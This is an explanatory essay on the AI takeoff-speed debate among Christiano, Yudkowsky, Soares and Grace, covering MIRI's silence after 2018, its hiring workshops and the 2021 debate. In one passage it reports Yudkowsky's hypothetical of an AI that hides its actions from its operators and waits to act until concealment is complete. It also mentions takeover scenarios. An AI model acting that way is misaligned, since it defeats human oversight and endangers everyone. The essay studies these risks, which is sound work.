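Yudkowsky said Grace's work raised the level of debate "by a lot", but he wanted her to spell out many of its steps. Our ancestors gained scientific ability very quickly, and he did not see why it was an answer to say that evolution wasn't selecting for it. He also found it hard to tell two kinds of argument apart. Some seemed to use average rates of technological progress as evidence of how much each unit of effort yields. Others seemed to rest on placing AI in a general category of technologies and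 requiring strong proof that it was an exception. He hoped to write up the details soon.

Soares objected to the word "discontinuity", which in his experience people usually attached to misinterpretations of his position. Different groups will build AI in different ways, and each system will improve along some curve. For Soares the key question was whether most early progress would come from existing systems moving up their curves or from new systems on steeper ones, rather than whether a system's intelligence would leap while it was learning. He expected some curves to be extremely steep early on, so that a new system might "blow past the entire edifice of human knowledge in an afternoon" shortly after it started working. His example was AlphaZero, the program from the company DeepMind that taught itself chess and Go. Nobody claimed that AlphaZero's own learning had massive jumps, but it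 was more than a slightly better-trained version of the earlier AlphaGo, because its designers had rebuilt the architecture and the new one learned much faster.

Grace replied that she usually meant one system doing much better than a previous system. That definition covers Soares's example, since a system that overtakes human knowledge in an afternoon is far better than its predecessor. Soares had shown that critics who argued about jumps during training might be arguing against the wrong claim, but Grace had not been arguing about those jumps. Her evidence that large leaps between successive products are rare was still relevant to what Soares expected. Neither he nor Yudkowsky addressed Christiano's claim that investors would pay for the weaker systems first.

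A commenter on Christiano's post who often had to explain MIRI's view gave a different account of the disagreement. The commenter usually described the view as "AGI destroys or saves the world within 5 years of being developed". The commenter thought MIRI and Christiano disagreed less about whether takeoff would last months or years than about whether something nearly as good as AGI in every strategically important way would come first. If that is right, MIRI was disputing the premise Christiano found most natural, and a few paragraphs about the word "discontinuity" could not have made this clear to readers.

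MIRI's post attracted little attention. LessWrong's index page on the subject, *AI takeoff*, shows 66 comments on Christiano's short post and one on Bensinger's.

### How readers interpreted the missing reply

Christiano's essay persuaded some readers directly. In the discussion under the LessWrong post, one reader reported moving towards continuous takeoff, mostly because of the section on chimpanzees. Another had moved strongly in the same direction, but "from a position of ignorance". A reader who already knew Christiano's view moved the other way, because they had expected a more convincing case from an essay with so much thought behind it. Someone who later recommended the post thought it had changed many people's opinions significantly. These reports come from a small group who chose to comment, and the reader who started from ignorance may be a case of turnover rather than persuasion.

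In April 2019, fourteen months after the two pieces appeared, a LessWrong user called SoerenMind asked whether anyone had written a rebuttal. SoerenMind had found no convincing one, and none from an established researcher that was longer than a comment. SoerenMind listed several possible reasons, including that the debate was over, that nobody had had the time and that the topic was too hard to explain, and wrote that "the longer there is no response, the less weight I put on" the possibility that supporters of fast takeoff were right. SoerenMind also pointed out that a rebuttal could motivate more people to work on MIRI's research, which seemed more urgent if takeoff would be fast.

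Bensinger replied for MIRI that its researchers had not had time to write a thorough response. He said that nobody should conclude from this that Soares, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein now agreed with Christiano or thought the disagreement unimportant. Their views had many parts to explain, and MIRI was trying to minimize the time its researchers spent on anything except deconfusion. Bensinger did not want other people to delay their own work on takeoff while waiting for Yudkowsky to write a blog post.

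Bensinger also sketched two reasons for the disagreement. Some people at MIRI, including Soares, suspected the world might already have far more computing power than an AGI would need, so the right algorithm could be very powerful as soon as someone found it. MIRI's researchers also tended to expect AGI to depend on new insights. Bensinger compared the dispute to two people in the early twentieth century guessing the power of a nuclear bomb without understanding nuclear physics, one imagining an improved version of TNT and the other a small sun. He called this an unfair caricature and said he was not using it as evidence that technologies sometimes advance in sudden jumps.

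The longest defense of fast takeoff in the thread came from someone who said they were not committed to the view. They imagined giving many copies of their 12-year-old self a thousand years to learn from the internet. The copies would probably achieve little, because they could not tell good information from bad or organize their work, but copies of their 19-year-old self might produce something extremely valuable. The writer thought this change might be abrupt, and that an AI could cross a similar threshold. They asked readers who found the sketch unconvincing not to consider fast takeoff even less likely as a result, since its real supporters might have better reasons.

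An AI safety researcher then described being in much the same position as SoerenMind. The researcher basically believed the arguments for continuous takeoff, and hesitated to accept them completely only because many others still expected a fast one. The researcher was surprised that no response had appeared in over a year. "Most of my work now takes continuous takeoff as a premise", the researcher added, because it made little sense to build on fast takeoff without a model that predicted it. Adopting a view as a working assumption requires less confidence than believing it, but people who read the resulting research may see the assumption without the doubts behind it.

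### Whether the slow view won by default

In 2020 or later, Bensinger opened another discussion on LessWrong about why people in AI safety had come to worry about different dangers. Many had once worried mainly about a single project whose AI takes over the world, as in the writings of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. More of them now worried about scenarios Christiano had described, including one in which obedient AI systems gradually steer society towards whatever is easy to measure.

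One commenter doubted that people favored Christiano's scenario because they had weighed all the arguments. The commenter suspected some optimism bias but thought "win by default" mattered more. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had stopped arguing for their scenarios while Christiano wrote detailed posts about his, so he won "in the absence of visible counterarguments". The commenter partly blamed themselves, because they had planned a point-by-point response to Christiano and Grace but never wrote it, even after people asked in public whether one existed.

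This is the clearest statement of the third explanation for the shift, and it comes from someone who disagreed with the winning side and had a reason to prefer that explanation. The commenter did not count how many people had changed their minds. Another participant agreed with much of the account but was worried by this omission, because they had no good idea what share of people in AI safety had changed their minds or how many were newcomers who had arrived with different views.

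The same two people also disagreed about what Yudkowsky believed. One thought he expected a team to find a last piece of "deep math" and then build an AGI that quickly took over. The other had always read this as an illustration of how fast things could go, and thought Yudkowsky had long since accepted that developers would build AGI by scaling up machine learning. Neither could point to a place where he had explained how a takeoff would go given modern machine learning, so even careful readers of the old material like them had to infer his current view.

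The shift may also have been smaller than it looked. In *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, Sammy Martin (2020) argued that people had only become less confident that takeoff would be discontinuous, disagreeing with observers who saw a complete change in the field's basic assumptions. His suggested reading included the original pieces by Christiano and AI Impacts, but only one item on discontinuous takeoff for MIRI's side, probably Bensinger's March 2018 post.

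### What the silence was evidence for

A reader in 2019 could have concluded from the lack of a reply that MIRI's researchers now agreed with Christiano, or that they still disagreed but had no good answer. The silence is weaker evidence for either conclusion if MIRI was likely to stay silent anyway.

Some invented numbers make this clearer. Suppose that a reader starts with even odds that Christiano has persuaded MIRI, and thinks that a persuaded MIRI would publish no reply 90 percent of the time. Let *s* be the chance that an unpersuaded MIRI would also publish nothing. By Bayes' rule,

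P(persuaded, given silence) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × *s*)

If MIRI normally defends its views in public, *s* might be 30 percent, and the reader's belief that MIRI has been persuaded rises from 50 to 75 percent. If MIRI has mostly stopped explaining its views, *s* might be 80 percent, and the belief rises only to 53 percent. By April 2019 readers had good reason to choose 80 percent, since Soares had announced MIRI's new priorities five months earlier. The starting belief of 50 percent is also generous, since Yudkowsky and Soares had both expressed disagreement in March 2018.

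SoerenMind gave fast takeoff less weight the longer MIRI stayed silent, which is reasonable only if each additional year is new evidence. If *s* is 30 percent and the years are independent, two years of silence would raise the belief to 90 percent. But a standing decision to put little effort into explaining its views would make MIRI's silence in one year depend on its silence in the last. After one quiet year caused by MIRI's priorities, a reader should expect another, so the second year adds very little evidence.

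Bensinger's denial was much stronger evidence than the silence. Suppose that MIRI would issue such a denial 60 percent of the time if it still disagreed with Christiano, and only 2 percent of the time if it had come to agree with him. The reader's beliefs then change as follows:

| Chance that an unpersuaded MIRI stays silent | Belief in persuasion after the silence | Belief in persuasion after the denial |
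|---|---|---|
| 30% | 75% | 9% |
| 80% | 53% | 4% |

Whichever assumption the reader started with, they should now be fairly sure that MIRI had not changed its mind.

The denial does much less to weaken the suspicion that MIRI had no good answer. Researchers with a strong reply but no time to write it would say that they were busy and that their views were complicated, but so would researchers who still felt sure of their conclusion and could no longer defend it. Bensinger's two reasons for the disagreement are some evidence that MIRI had an answer, but he gave no argument for them, and Christiano had already replied to the idea that AGI would depend on a new insight. The silence was weak evidence for this suspicion too, because MIRI's priorities made silence likely whether or not it had a good answer.

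Bensinger's answer mattered to people who gave fast takeoff some weight out of respect for those who believed in it, because they learned from it that the disagreement still existed. It could do little for the researcher who had assumed continuous takeoff for lack of a model that predicted anything else, since only a detailed argument could have supplied such a model. Another user later asked Bensinger whether the longer reply had appeared, and he said it had not.

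## Who recruited and taught the newcomers

MIRI stopped publishing most of its research in the middle of its biggest hiring drive. In 2018 and 2019 a few hundred programmers and mathematicians probably spent several days or weeks with its staff, so MIRI did not at first lose contact with newcomers. Most of that contact ended in 2020, shortly before other organisations began training far more people. Some of the new teachers had worked at MIRI.

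### The hiring drive of 2018 and 2019

At the end of 2017 MIRI set a goal of adding ten research staff within two years, a plan that MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) summed up as "grow big and grow fast". By November 2018 it had added two, and MIRI (2018) still called ten "doable (though ambitious)". In May 2019 it lowered its forecast to between six and eight. By that December MIRI had eight more researchers than two years earlier and expected a ninth in February, which would bring the research team to 20.

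Most of the new researchers came through AI Risk for Computer Scientists, a series of 4.5-day workshops that MIRI ran with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques. MIRI held eight workshops each year in 2018 and 2019, and planned ten for 2020. The workshops were free, and MIRI paid for participants' travel from anywhere in the world. At about 15 people per workshop, the 16 held in 2018 and 2019 would have reached roughly 240 people if nobody came twice.

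Buck Shlegeris, a software engineer on MIRI's research staff, chose the participants. According to Nate Soares's post announcing the secrecy rule, Shlegeris admitted people who seemed likely to meet MIRI's technical standard for hiring. They didn't need a doctorate or machine learning experience. Shlegeris also selected the recipients of a $150,000 retraining fund, which paid skilled people to spend three to six months preparing for alignment work.

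Mathematicians had a separate summer programme, which lasted about two and a half weeks. In September 2018, MIRI (2018) reported more than 170 applications for that year's 30 places, up from 50 applications for 20 places the year before. Six research interns also attended as part of a ten-week stay, and three more came later in the year. MIRI therefore had more applicants than it could take before it announced its secrecy rule, but we can't tell from these numbers whether the rule put anyone off.

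Funding for this work continued after the announcement. In February 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of about $2.65 million over two years, which MIRI planned to spend partly on the summer programme, the workshops and internships.

This seems at odds with Soares's statement that MIRI was not engaged in field-building. In its review of 2018, MIRI reported putting a large share of its capacity into growing its team and into "increasing the amount of alignment research in the world". MIRI used the workshops partly for hiring, but most participants never joined. Of those who came in 2018, one had taken a full-time job at MIRI by the following May and four had become interns. MIRI thought about ten more had good prospects of joining within a year, but it hired only about six researchers from any source between January 2019 and February 2020, so several of the ten can't have joined. Other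 participants had already gone to different safety organisations.

It is less clear what participants learned about takeoff. MIRI's web page for the workshops, *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*, lists rationality training, forecasting, possible research paths and "different people's ideas of where the technical problems are". That list sounds like a survey of the field. The summer programme was closer to an introduction to MIRI's own thinking. The 2019 announcement, *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open*, promised "a breadth-first grounding in the MIRI perspective on AI safety".

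Neither description mentions takeoff speed. The essays that MIRI picked out from the 2018 summer programme were about mathematical logic, utility functions and how an AI might learn human values. Participants may well have heard the case for fast takeoff in conversation with MIRI researchers, and some could have found that more persuasive than an essay. But people who weren't there can't examine an argument made in conversation or assign it as course reading.

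### Staff numbers and the end of the workshops

MIRI's tax filings give a rough picture of its size. The employee counts in the table below come from Civic Intelligence's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* for 2018, Intellispect for 2021, Civic Intelligence's *Machine Intelligence Research* for 2022 and MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) for 2024. The salary column is the sum of the executive pay and other wages listed in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

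| Year | Employees | Salaries |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | – | $1.2 million |
| 2018 | 26 | $1.9 million |
| 2019 | about 30 (in December) | $3.2 million |
| 2020 | – | $4.1 million |
| 2021 | 31 | $4.0 million |
| 2022 | 32 | $3.5 million |
| 2023 | – | $4.1 million |
| 2024 | 28 | $4.3 million |

The filings count everyone who worked for MIRI at any point in the year, so they overstate its size at any one time. Total salaries are an even rougher guide to staff numbers. For example, they fell by about $440,000 between 2021 and 2022, which is less than the 2021 pay of a single engineer who no longer appears among the highest-paid staff in 2022.

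Even so, the table shows that MIRI stopped growing and remained at around 30 people while the field expanded. It did not shrink dramatically after its research failed. Lack of money can't have been the reason it stopped growing, because MIRI received $25.6 million in 2021, more than three times its income in any earlier year.

The staff's work also changed while their number stayed steady. Some people who had worked on the failed programme left at the end of 2020. In 2022 MIRI started a new machine learning team to pursue a research agenda that Soares sponsored, while its leaders were still looking for promising directions. By 2024 its tax filing described its main activities as research to support AI governance and outreach to the public and policymakers. With 28 people doing this work, MIRI had much less need for a steady supply of Haskell programmers than it had in 2018.

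MIRI held its last workshops in late 2019 and early 2020, before its research stopped. It wrote on its web page that, as of 2023, it was not actively planning more, but gave no reason. The pandemic is the obvious explanation for 2020, since nobody could hold a residential retreat that spring.

The pandemic probably interrupted the workshops, but it doesn't explain why they didn't return in 2021 or 2022. By then the research that needed engineers had failed and MIRI had given it up, which probably removed the reason to restart the workshops. Shlegeris, who had chosen the participants, had also left to help found another organisation. MIRI recommended that organisation to people looking for alignment work, because it needed engineers more than MIRI did.

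MIRI's spending on events fits this account. Its filings record about $274,000 for conferences and meetings in 2018 and about $50,000 in 2022. MIRI was considering a shorter version of the summer programme for 2020, but its review of that year does not mention one.

Secrecy itself therefore had little to do with MIRI's loss of contact with newcomers. If the research had succeeded, MIRI would probably have kept meeting a hundred or more potential researchers every year, whether or not it published.

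### What former MIRI staff taught

People who spent time at MIRI and then trained others could spread its views even if MIRI published nothing. Two of its researchers from this period, Shlegeris and Evan Hubinger, later had a large influence on newcomers, but neither made fast takeoff central to what he taught.

Hubinger came to MIRI as a research intern and joined the staff in late 2019, after writing *Risks from Learned Optimization* with Garrabrant and others. He planned to work on making "amplification" safe. Amplification is Christiano's proposal for training powerful AI by having a person work with many copies of a weaker system. Yudkowsky had published a long critique of it in 2018, but MIRI still described Hubinger's work as "quite exciting". MIRI did not require its researchers to agree much with its leaders. It had a flat management structure and prided itself on letting researchers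 form their own models of the alignment problem.

In *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (December 2020), Hubinger wrote that the speed and continuity of takeoff were important, but "relatively less important" than many other ways in which takeoffs could differ. He was more interested in how similar the AI systems would be to one another. A takeoff is homogeneous if the world ends up with a single AI or many copies of one, and heterogeneous if developers train many AIs in very different ways.

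Hubinger cared most about whether the systems would be equally well aligned. If they are, a first system that pursues the wrong goal will probably have successors that do the same. Getting the first one right is then critical even in a slow, continuous takeoff, much as it would be in a fast one.

MIRI had reached nearly the same conclusion from its forecast of a fast takeoff, but Hubinger started from a different premise. His students could learn MIRI's caution about the first powerful system without accepting the fast-takeoff forecast.

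The premise is open to dispute because developers might notice a flaw in an early system and fix it in later ones, and a slow takeoff would give them more time to do so. A commenter on *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* agreed that a discontinuity would mean fewer warnings, but denied that similar alignment across systems would produce one. The commenter thought the usual arguments against sudden jumps in a single system applied equally to all AI systems as a group.

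Hubinger began mentoring while he was still at MIRI, and in 2020 he helped Adam Shimi and Mark Xu start work in AI safety. Shimi wrote an explanation of one of Christiano's ideas, and Xu wrote about whether ordinary training would produce an AI that deceives its makers. Xu later joined the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. This is only one case, but it shows that a newcomer taught by someone at MIRI did not necessarily take MIRI's side of the argument. Hubinger appears in MIRI's tax filings until 2022. He then moved to the AI company Anthropic.

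Shlegeris left MIRI and in 2021 helped found Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit that runs practical alignment experiments. He disagreed with Hubinger about how much takeoff speed matters. In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, Shlegeris (2022) compared what people worried about catastrophe from AI would be doing in slow and fast takeoffs. In a slow takeoff, alignment problems show up in systems well short of AGI, so companies have their own reasons to study them and much of the research happens in industry. In a fast takeoff, those early problems don't appear, and the people who were already worried do a larger share of the work.

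This is practical career advice that treats the speed of takeoff as an open question. Someone who expects a slow takeoff should ask what they can add to research that companies will pay for anyway. Someone who expects a fast one has more reason to work on problems with no commercial value yet, which is roughly what MIRI had been doing since 2014.

Hubinger and Shlegeris are only two of the dozens of people who worked at MIRI in these years, and their views are easy to trace because they wrote a lot in public. Former staff who still expected a fast takeoff but said little about it would be harder to identify. But Hubinger and Shlegeris taught and hired far more people than most of their colleagues did, so their views are a better guide to what newcomers heard than the average view of all former staff.

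### What newcomers met instead

In 2018 Soares counted four teams dedicated to technical alignment: MIRI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, and the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. He called the other three "top-of-their-class research groups" and recommended them to anyone who wanted to make a difference. Even before the field began to grow, then, three of the four teams a newcomer might join were outside MIRI.

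The other teams had their own views on takeoff. Christiano was at OpenAI when Soares wrote. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at CHAI, edited a newsletter that summarised new alignment research for much of the field, and he later became a senior safety researcher at DeepMind. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah said slow takeoff was much more likely than fast takeoff.

Shah gave this as one of his disagreements with MIRI, and said that understanding those disagreements better was one thing that might change his beliefs. This is useful evidence about MIRI's silence because it doesn't require guessing what readers inferred. Shah did not take the lack of a reply as a concession. He knew MIRI disagreed but still lacked an explanation he could weigh against his own view. Many newcomers learned about the field through his summaries, so an argument that reached him could have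 reached many of them too.

OpenAI's plans also leaned towards gradual change. According to the essay *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, OpenAI's strategy assumed that the safest course was for AGI to arrive soon and for takeoff then to be slow and continuous. A company could believe this route was safest and still fear that takeoff would be fast, but staff who work within such a plan will spend most of their time on the problems of a gradual transition.

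From 2021 many people entered the field through courses. Organisers in Cambridge, England, launched AGI Safety Fundamentals that year, in which small groups read a set of texts each week and discussed them with a facilitator. Richard Ngo wrote the curriculum. A few months earlier he had published a reply to one of Christiano's arguments against a hard takeoff, so he was not simply a supporter of Christiano's position.

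Until late 2021, a teacher of such a course could assign two detailed 2018 essays arguing for slow takeoff. The long texts by the main advocates of fast takeoff all dated from 2014 or earlier, and none of them discussed the kind of AI system that students were reading about in the news. MIRI's silence could therefore affect teaching even if the teacher wanted to present both sides fairly.

Later teaching material did cover both possibilities. In its online textbook, CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, asks whether AI's abilities and effects will increase "gradually over years, or explosively over days or weeks", and sorts takeoff scenarios by speed, continuity, homogeneity and polarity. Polarity is the degree to which power is concentrated in a few AI systems, so it largely overlaps with locality. Hubinger had used the term homogeneity, which suggests that an idea from inside MIRI did reach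 students, though not one about takeoff speed.

The textbook's contrast also leaves out takeoff speeds in the middle of the range, including the two-year takeoff that Yudkowsky thought would be fast enough for his argument. A student who learns that the fast view means days or weeks may reject it for a reason that does not apply to Yudkowsky's version. This is less serious than leaving out the fast view altogether.

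The mentoring programme MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) works more like an apprenticeship. Newcomers spend several months on a research project under an experienced researcher, so what they hear about takeoff depends heavily on their mentor. MATS began as a small pilot at the end of 2021. Its first mentor was Hubinger, who was still on MIRI's staff and thought takeoff speed mattered less than other questions.

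MATS soon added mentors from AI companies and other research groups and grew quickly. By 2025 it was admitting roughly a hundred people per cohort, more than three times as many as MIRI's summer programme had admitted in 2018, and running more than one cohort a year. It was also only one of several ways into the field. MIRI had about as many employees as in 2018 and no longer ran a comparable programme, so its share of the teaching had become very small.

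### Whether mentoring changed anyone's mind

Newcomers and their teachers may both have expected a slow takeoff because they chose each other, rather than because the teachers persuaded the newcomers. Someone who already finds Christiano convincing is more likely to apply to work with a researcher who agrees with him. The two would then share a view at the end of the programme even if neither had influenced the other.

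MIRI's reports on its workshops and fellowships can't distinguish between these possibilities. They record how many people came, who took jobs or internships, and what participants wrote, but not what anyone believed about takeoff at the start or the end.

A convincing test would compare newcomers' views when they apply with their views some months after they finish, and do the same for rejected applicants. The roughly 140 people rejected from MIRI's 2018 summer programme would have made a good comparison group. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 percent of each group expected a fast takeoff when they applied, and that a year later 25 percent of participants and 30 percent of rejected applicants did. The share among participants would have fallen by 15 points, but 10 of those points would reflect what everyone interested in the subject was reading that year, so only the other 5 could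 be the effect of the programme.

Rejected applicants differ from successful ones, which is a weakness of this design. Comparing people just above and just below the cutoff would reduce the problem, but with 30 places there would be too few of them to detect a small effect. A programme as large as MATS could do better by comparing scholars who ranked the same mentors but ended up with different ones. If only the scholars whose mentors expected a fast takeoff moved towards that view, their earlier opinions could not easily explain the difference.

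## The debate of late 2021 and its effect on readers

Yudkowsky did not answer *Takeoff speeds* at length until September 14, 2021, more than three and a half years after Christiano published it. Richard Ngo had asked for a response, and Yudkowsky spent over four hours in a chat room reading the essay and typing his objections section by section. Christiano joined late in the evening, and the two argued until after midnight. They talked again a week later with Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI forecasting at Open Philanthropy. MIRI (2021) published the first conversation on its blog on November 22. It is a chat log in which the two men often misunderstand each other, so it is much harder to follow than the essay.

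### Precursors with little effect

Yudkowsky agreed that a slightly worse AI would probably come before an extremely powerful one, but he denied that the weaker AI would already have transformed the world. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he complained that the essay repeatedly suggests that 95 percent of the technology should produce at least 10 percent of the impact. Chimpanzees, he said, have at least 95 percent of the human brain's "tech" but nowhere near 10 percent of our effect on the environment. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95 percent of its ideas handled a tenth as many transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful airplane, but none of them was a working airplane that was only slightly slower.

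He also thought that steady progress could produce a sudden change in how an AI behaves. Suppose an AI wants to do something its operators would stop, and it is gradually getting better at hiding its actions. It does nothing while it can hide only 95 percent of them, because the operators would catch it, and it acts once it is confident of hiding them all.

These examples show that similar technologies can have different impacts, which is all Yudkowsky said he was trying to show. They don't show how often this happens, because famous breakthroughs are a biased sample. AI Impacts had by then found ten large jumps across 38 historical trends, but it had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them. A commenter on a later conversation in the series tried to avoid this bias and estimated a rate of about 24 percent. Rohin Shah thought the figure for AI should be lower, perhaps 5 percent.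 Either rate would make a jump unusual, but 24 percent is far too high to rule one out.

### Self-improvement as a chain reaction

Christiano had argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that feedback loops do not behave so smoothly. He returned to the example of the nuclear reactor and pointed to the "very huge gap in output behavior" between a multiplication factor of 0.999 and one of 1.001.

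If each neutron gives rise to *k* new ones on average, a single neutron becomes *k^n* neutrons after *n* generations:

| Generations | *k* = 0.999 | *k* = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 300 | 0.74 | 1.35 |
| 700 | 0.50 | 2.01 |
| 5,000 | 0.007 | 148 |

Yudkowsky is right that one reaction dies out while the other grows without limit, but after 300 generations they still differ by less than a factor of two. The gap matters in a reactor because thousands of generations pass every second. If an AI needed a week for each round of self-improvement, a factor of 1.001 would take about 13 years to double the pace of improvement, while a factor of 1.1 would take a little over seven weeks.

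A fast takeoff therefore needs very short rounds, or a factor that quickly rises well above 1. Yudkowsky expected this because, once a system works, its makers can run it on 100 times as many processors, and it may think some thoughts 10,000 times as fast as a person. The comparison with a reactor doesn't support these claims about AI.

The comparison also leaves out human researchers, who go on making improvements whatever the AI does. Suppose they contribute one improvement per round, and each improvement allows the AI to add *k* more in the next round. If *k* is below 1, the total settles at

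1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1 / (1 − *k*)

improvements per round. A factor of 0.5 doubles the pace of research, and a factor of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. AI could therefore have enormous effects before it reached the threshold, as Christiano expected. But if *k* climbed from 0.5 to 1 within a few weeks, hardly anyone would have time to notice. Yudkowsky pointed out that Fermi's pile was already almost critical an hour before it became critical.

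In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander found the reactor comparison confusing for another reason. Reactors lose neutrons, but an AI keeps the improvements it has made, so any AI that can consistently improve itself is above the threshold in some sense. The comparison can still hold if *k* counts the new improvements that each improvement makes possible, because new improvements can run out even if the AI keeps all its earlier ones.

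Alexander also doubted that there was a wide gap between AI that helps a little with research and AI that can do all of it. He suspected that in some laboratories interns do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for the hardest problems. AI that wrote code was already making research slightly easier, and he saw no particular evidence that this gradual progress would end in a sudden jump.

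### Regulation and economic output

In Yudkowsky's main forecast, the world economy grows at its usual few percent a year until an AI suddenly kills everyone. The four-year doubling of output that Christiano predicted never happens, largely because governments and companies don't let AI do very much. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, so designing one in an hour would achieve little while permission to sell it took years. A company might develop the technology for a true self-driving car, but the world would end a few years before regulators would have approved it.

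Christiano thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to build things. He listed factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment as areas where AI could have large effects. In the follow-up conversations, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed industries that regulators and consumers hardly touch. Cotra mentioned chip design and shipping logistics, and said Google already used machine learning to distribute work among its chips. Christiano expected computer and software production to account for 10 to 20 percent of world output by the time AI took over its own improvement.

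Yudkowsky partly conceded the point. He said that if computing capacity made up 2.5 percent of world output and then quadrupled, this would start to feel like part of a fast takeoff, even though total output would have grown by less than 10 percent.

The regulation argument is a reason to distrust economic output as a measure, but it does not suggest that AI's abilities will jump. It also makes the fast view harder to test. Christiano had assumed that if an AI could end the world without warning, other AI products should sometimes appear without warning and earn vast sums. He said his main update from the first evening was that Yudkowsky did not predict this, because Yudkowsky expected regulation and general sluggishness to get in the way.

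### Christiano on investment

One of Yudkowsky's favorite recent examples of a jump was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Christiano replied that such jumps happen where few people have been working. Individual programmers had set the earlier records in computer Go before a large laboratory made many years of progress at once. He expected companies to invest trillions of dollars in AI before the most powerful systems arrived, and to have already made the easy improvements by then.

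Christiano first estimated that AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, was about five years ahead of the previous trend. He then checked DeepMind's figures, which showed it about 3,200 points above a 2012 program on the Elo scale, a rating of players based on their results against each other. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, so this was 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of the trend. Christiano made some allowance for better hardware and unreliable ratings, and settled on about ten years.

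This was still consistent with Christiano's explanation, since few people had invested in Go. But the explanation only helps his case if the first extremely powerful AI comes from a crowded part of the industry, and Yudkowsky denied that it had to. He borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's idea of "secrets", which are important things that someone could discover but few people know. He argued that companies might spend a trillion dollars on AI and still neglect the path that leads to AGI. Someone could then spend $1 billion on that path before anyone else had spent $100 million. The Wright brothers, for example, accounted for only a tiny part of what the world was spending on better ways to travel.

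Christiano's investment argument now had the reply it had lacked in 2018, which was that investors can't pay for the weaker versions of a technology first if they don't know which technology it is. Christiano answered that inventions from neglected fields usually start out small. The Wright brothers' airplane had to improve a lot before it was important, and by then many more people were working on airplanes. He accepted nuclear weapons as the most extreme case, but noted that even the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars. He thought deep learning already looked like an industry, with an increasingly clear roadmap and fewer big surprises.

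Yudkowsky could imagine AGI arriving in the middle of an AI gold rush, as Christiano expected, and thought everyone would still die. He objected to treating that scenario as the default.

### When AI overtakes human researchers

Christiano's other main answer was that AI would take over its own improvement when it could make progress alone about as fast as people did. If AI's output had been doubling once a year, AI would take over when it could produce the next doubling by itself in about a year, and the doublings after that would take six months, then three, and so on. He asked why AI should overtake people only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds.

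This is still extremely fast. If one doubling takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all of them together take no more than a year. Cotra recalled that Yudkowsky had allowed for anything from two hours to a couple of years for AI to go from subhuman to superhuman. She said the upper end of that range was basically what Christiano believed.

The two men also agreed that an AI able to reach superintelligence by itself in two years would come before one that could do it in two hours, but they disagreed about whether it would come more than two years earlier. Christiano guessed that the time required would halve every year. At that rate, it would take about 13 years to fall from two years to two hours, and the slower AI would have reached superintelligence long before the faster one existed.

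Yudkowsky did not think there was any such smooth curve. He doubted that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could improve itself into a superintelligence even if it had a billion times longer to think than future systems would. Cotra suggested that both men expected the time AI would need to do this to drop from infinity to some finite number. Yudkowsky expected that number to be small from the start, while Christiano expected it to be large and then fall. Christiano agreed that this was probably their main disagreement.

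Human evolution was the best evidence they had about such thresholds, and Cotra asked what would follow if humans had overtaken chimpanzees mainly by growing larger brains. Yudkowsky said that would be a very different world and would affect his views on takeoff. But he argued that if size were enough, elephants, whose brains weigh three to four times as much as ours, or large dinosaurs should have become intelligent first, so our ancestors must have had better algorithms.

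Christiano thought that size was the big difference between chimpanzee and human brains. Elephants seemed to have far fewer connections between brain cells, and the brains of primates and birds had been growing unusually quickly long before humans appeared. Cotra observed that Yudkowsky had argued for new algorithms somewhere between dinosaurs and humans, but not yet for a major one between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky conceded that his model did not require the later one in the same way, although he expected many changes to the brain's algorithms in that period too. His concession weakens the comparison with chimpanzees as evidence for a single decisive insight.

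### Too few early predictions

Christiano's most persistent complaint was that the fast-takeoff view predicted almost nothing until it was too late. Yudkowsky had written that people who accepted arguments for slow takeoff kept being surprised by systems such as AlphaGo and GPT-3. Christiano replied that nobody could claim such a record without making predictions in advance. He offered to bet on any topic Yudkowsky chose in AI, science or technology.

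In the comments under the published transcript, Yudkowsky described his story as business as usual until the world starts to end sharply, and Christiano's as smooth growth that ends the world smoothly. Both would forecast the next few years by extending existing trends, so their forecasts would usually match. Christiano accepted that this was possible, but said that in that case Yudkowsky could not look back in five years and say that the world had turned out as he predicted.

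Yudkowsky and Christiano named a few signs that would favor one side or the other. Yudkowsky said that if spending on a single AGI project passed $50 billion, an observer should lean weakly towards Christiano's view, and that spending of $10 trillion would favor it much more strongly, perhaps by a factor of 20. Christiano said he would lean towards Yudkowsky's view if AI looked very capable but added little economic value, or if changes in design helped as much as making a model ten times larger.

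Christiano and Yudkowsky otherwise mostly judged results after seeing them. In a later conversation, Yudkowsky said that EfficientZero, a program that had reportedly learned Atari games from 100,000 frames, would refute Christiano's view of current AI if the report was true. Two weeks earlier, he had counted another result very slightly in Christiano's favor.

### Yudkowsky on his own silence

Yudkowsky also wrote that when he left essays like Christiano's unanswered, "people find them comforting and nod along". He thought his answers were less comforting and, because they were more concrete, readers found it easier to think of objections. Another essay would then appear three months later. He had tried to teach people to see through such arguments themselves, but believed he had failed and saw no reason to think another long series of posts would work. He said he was tired and no longer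 had the energy for calm argument, a mood that became much more public in 2022.

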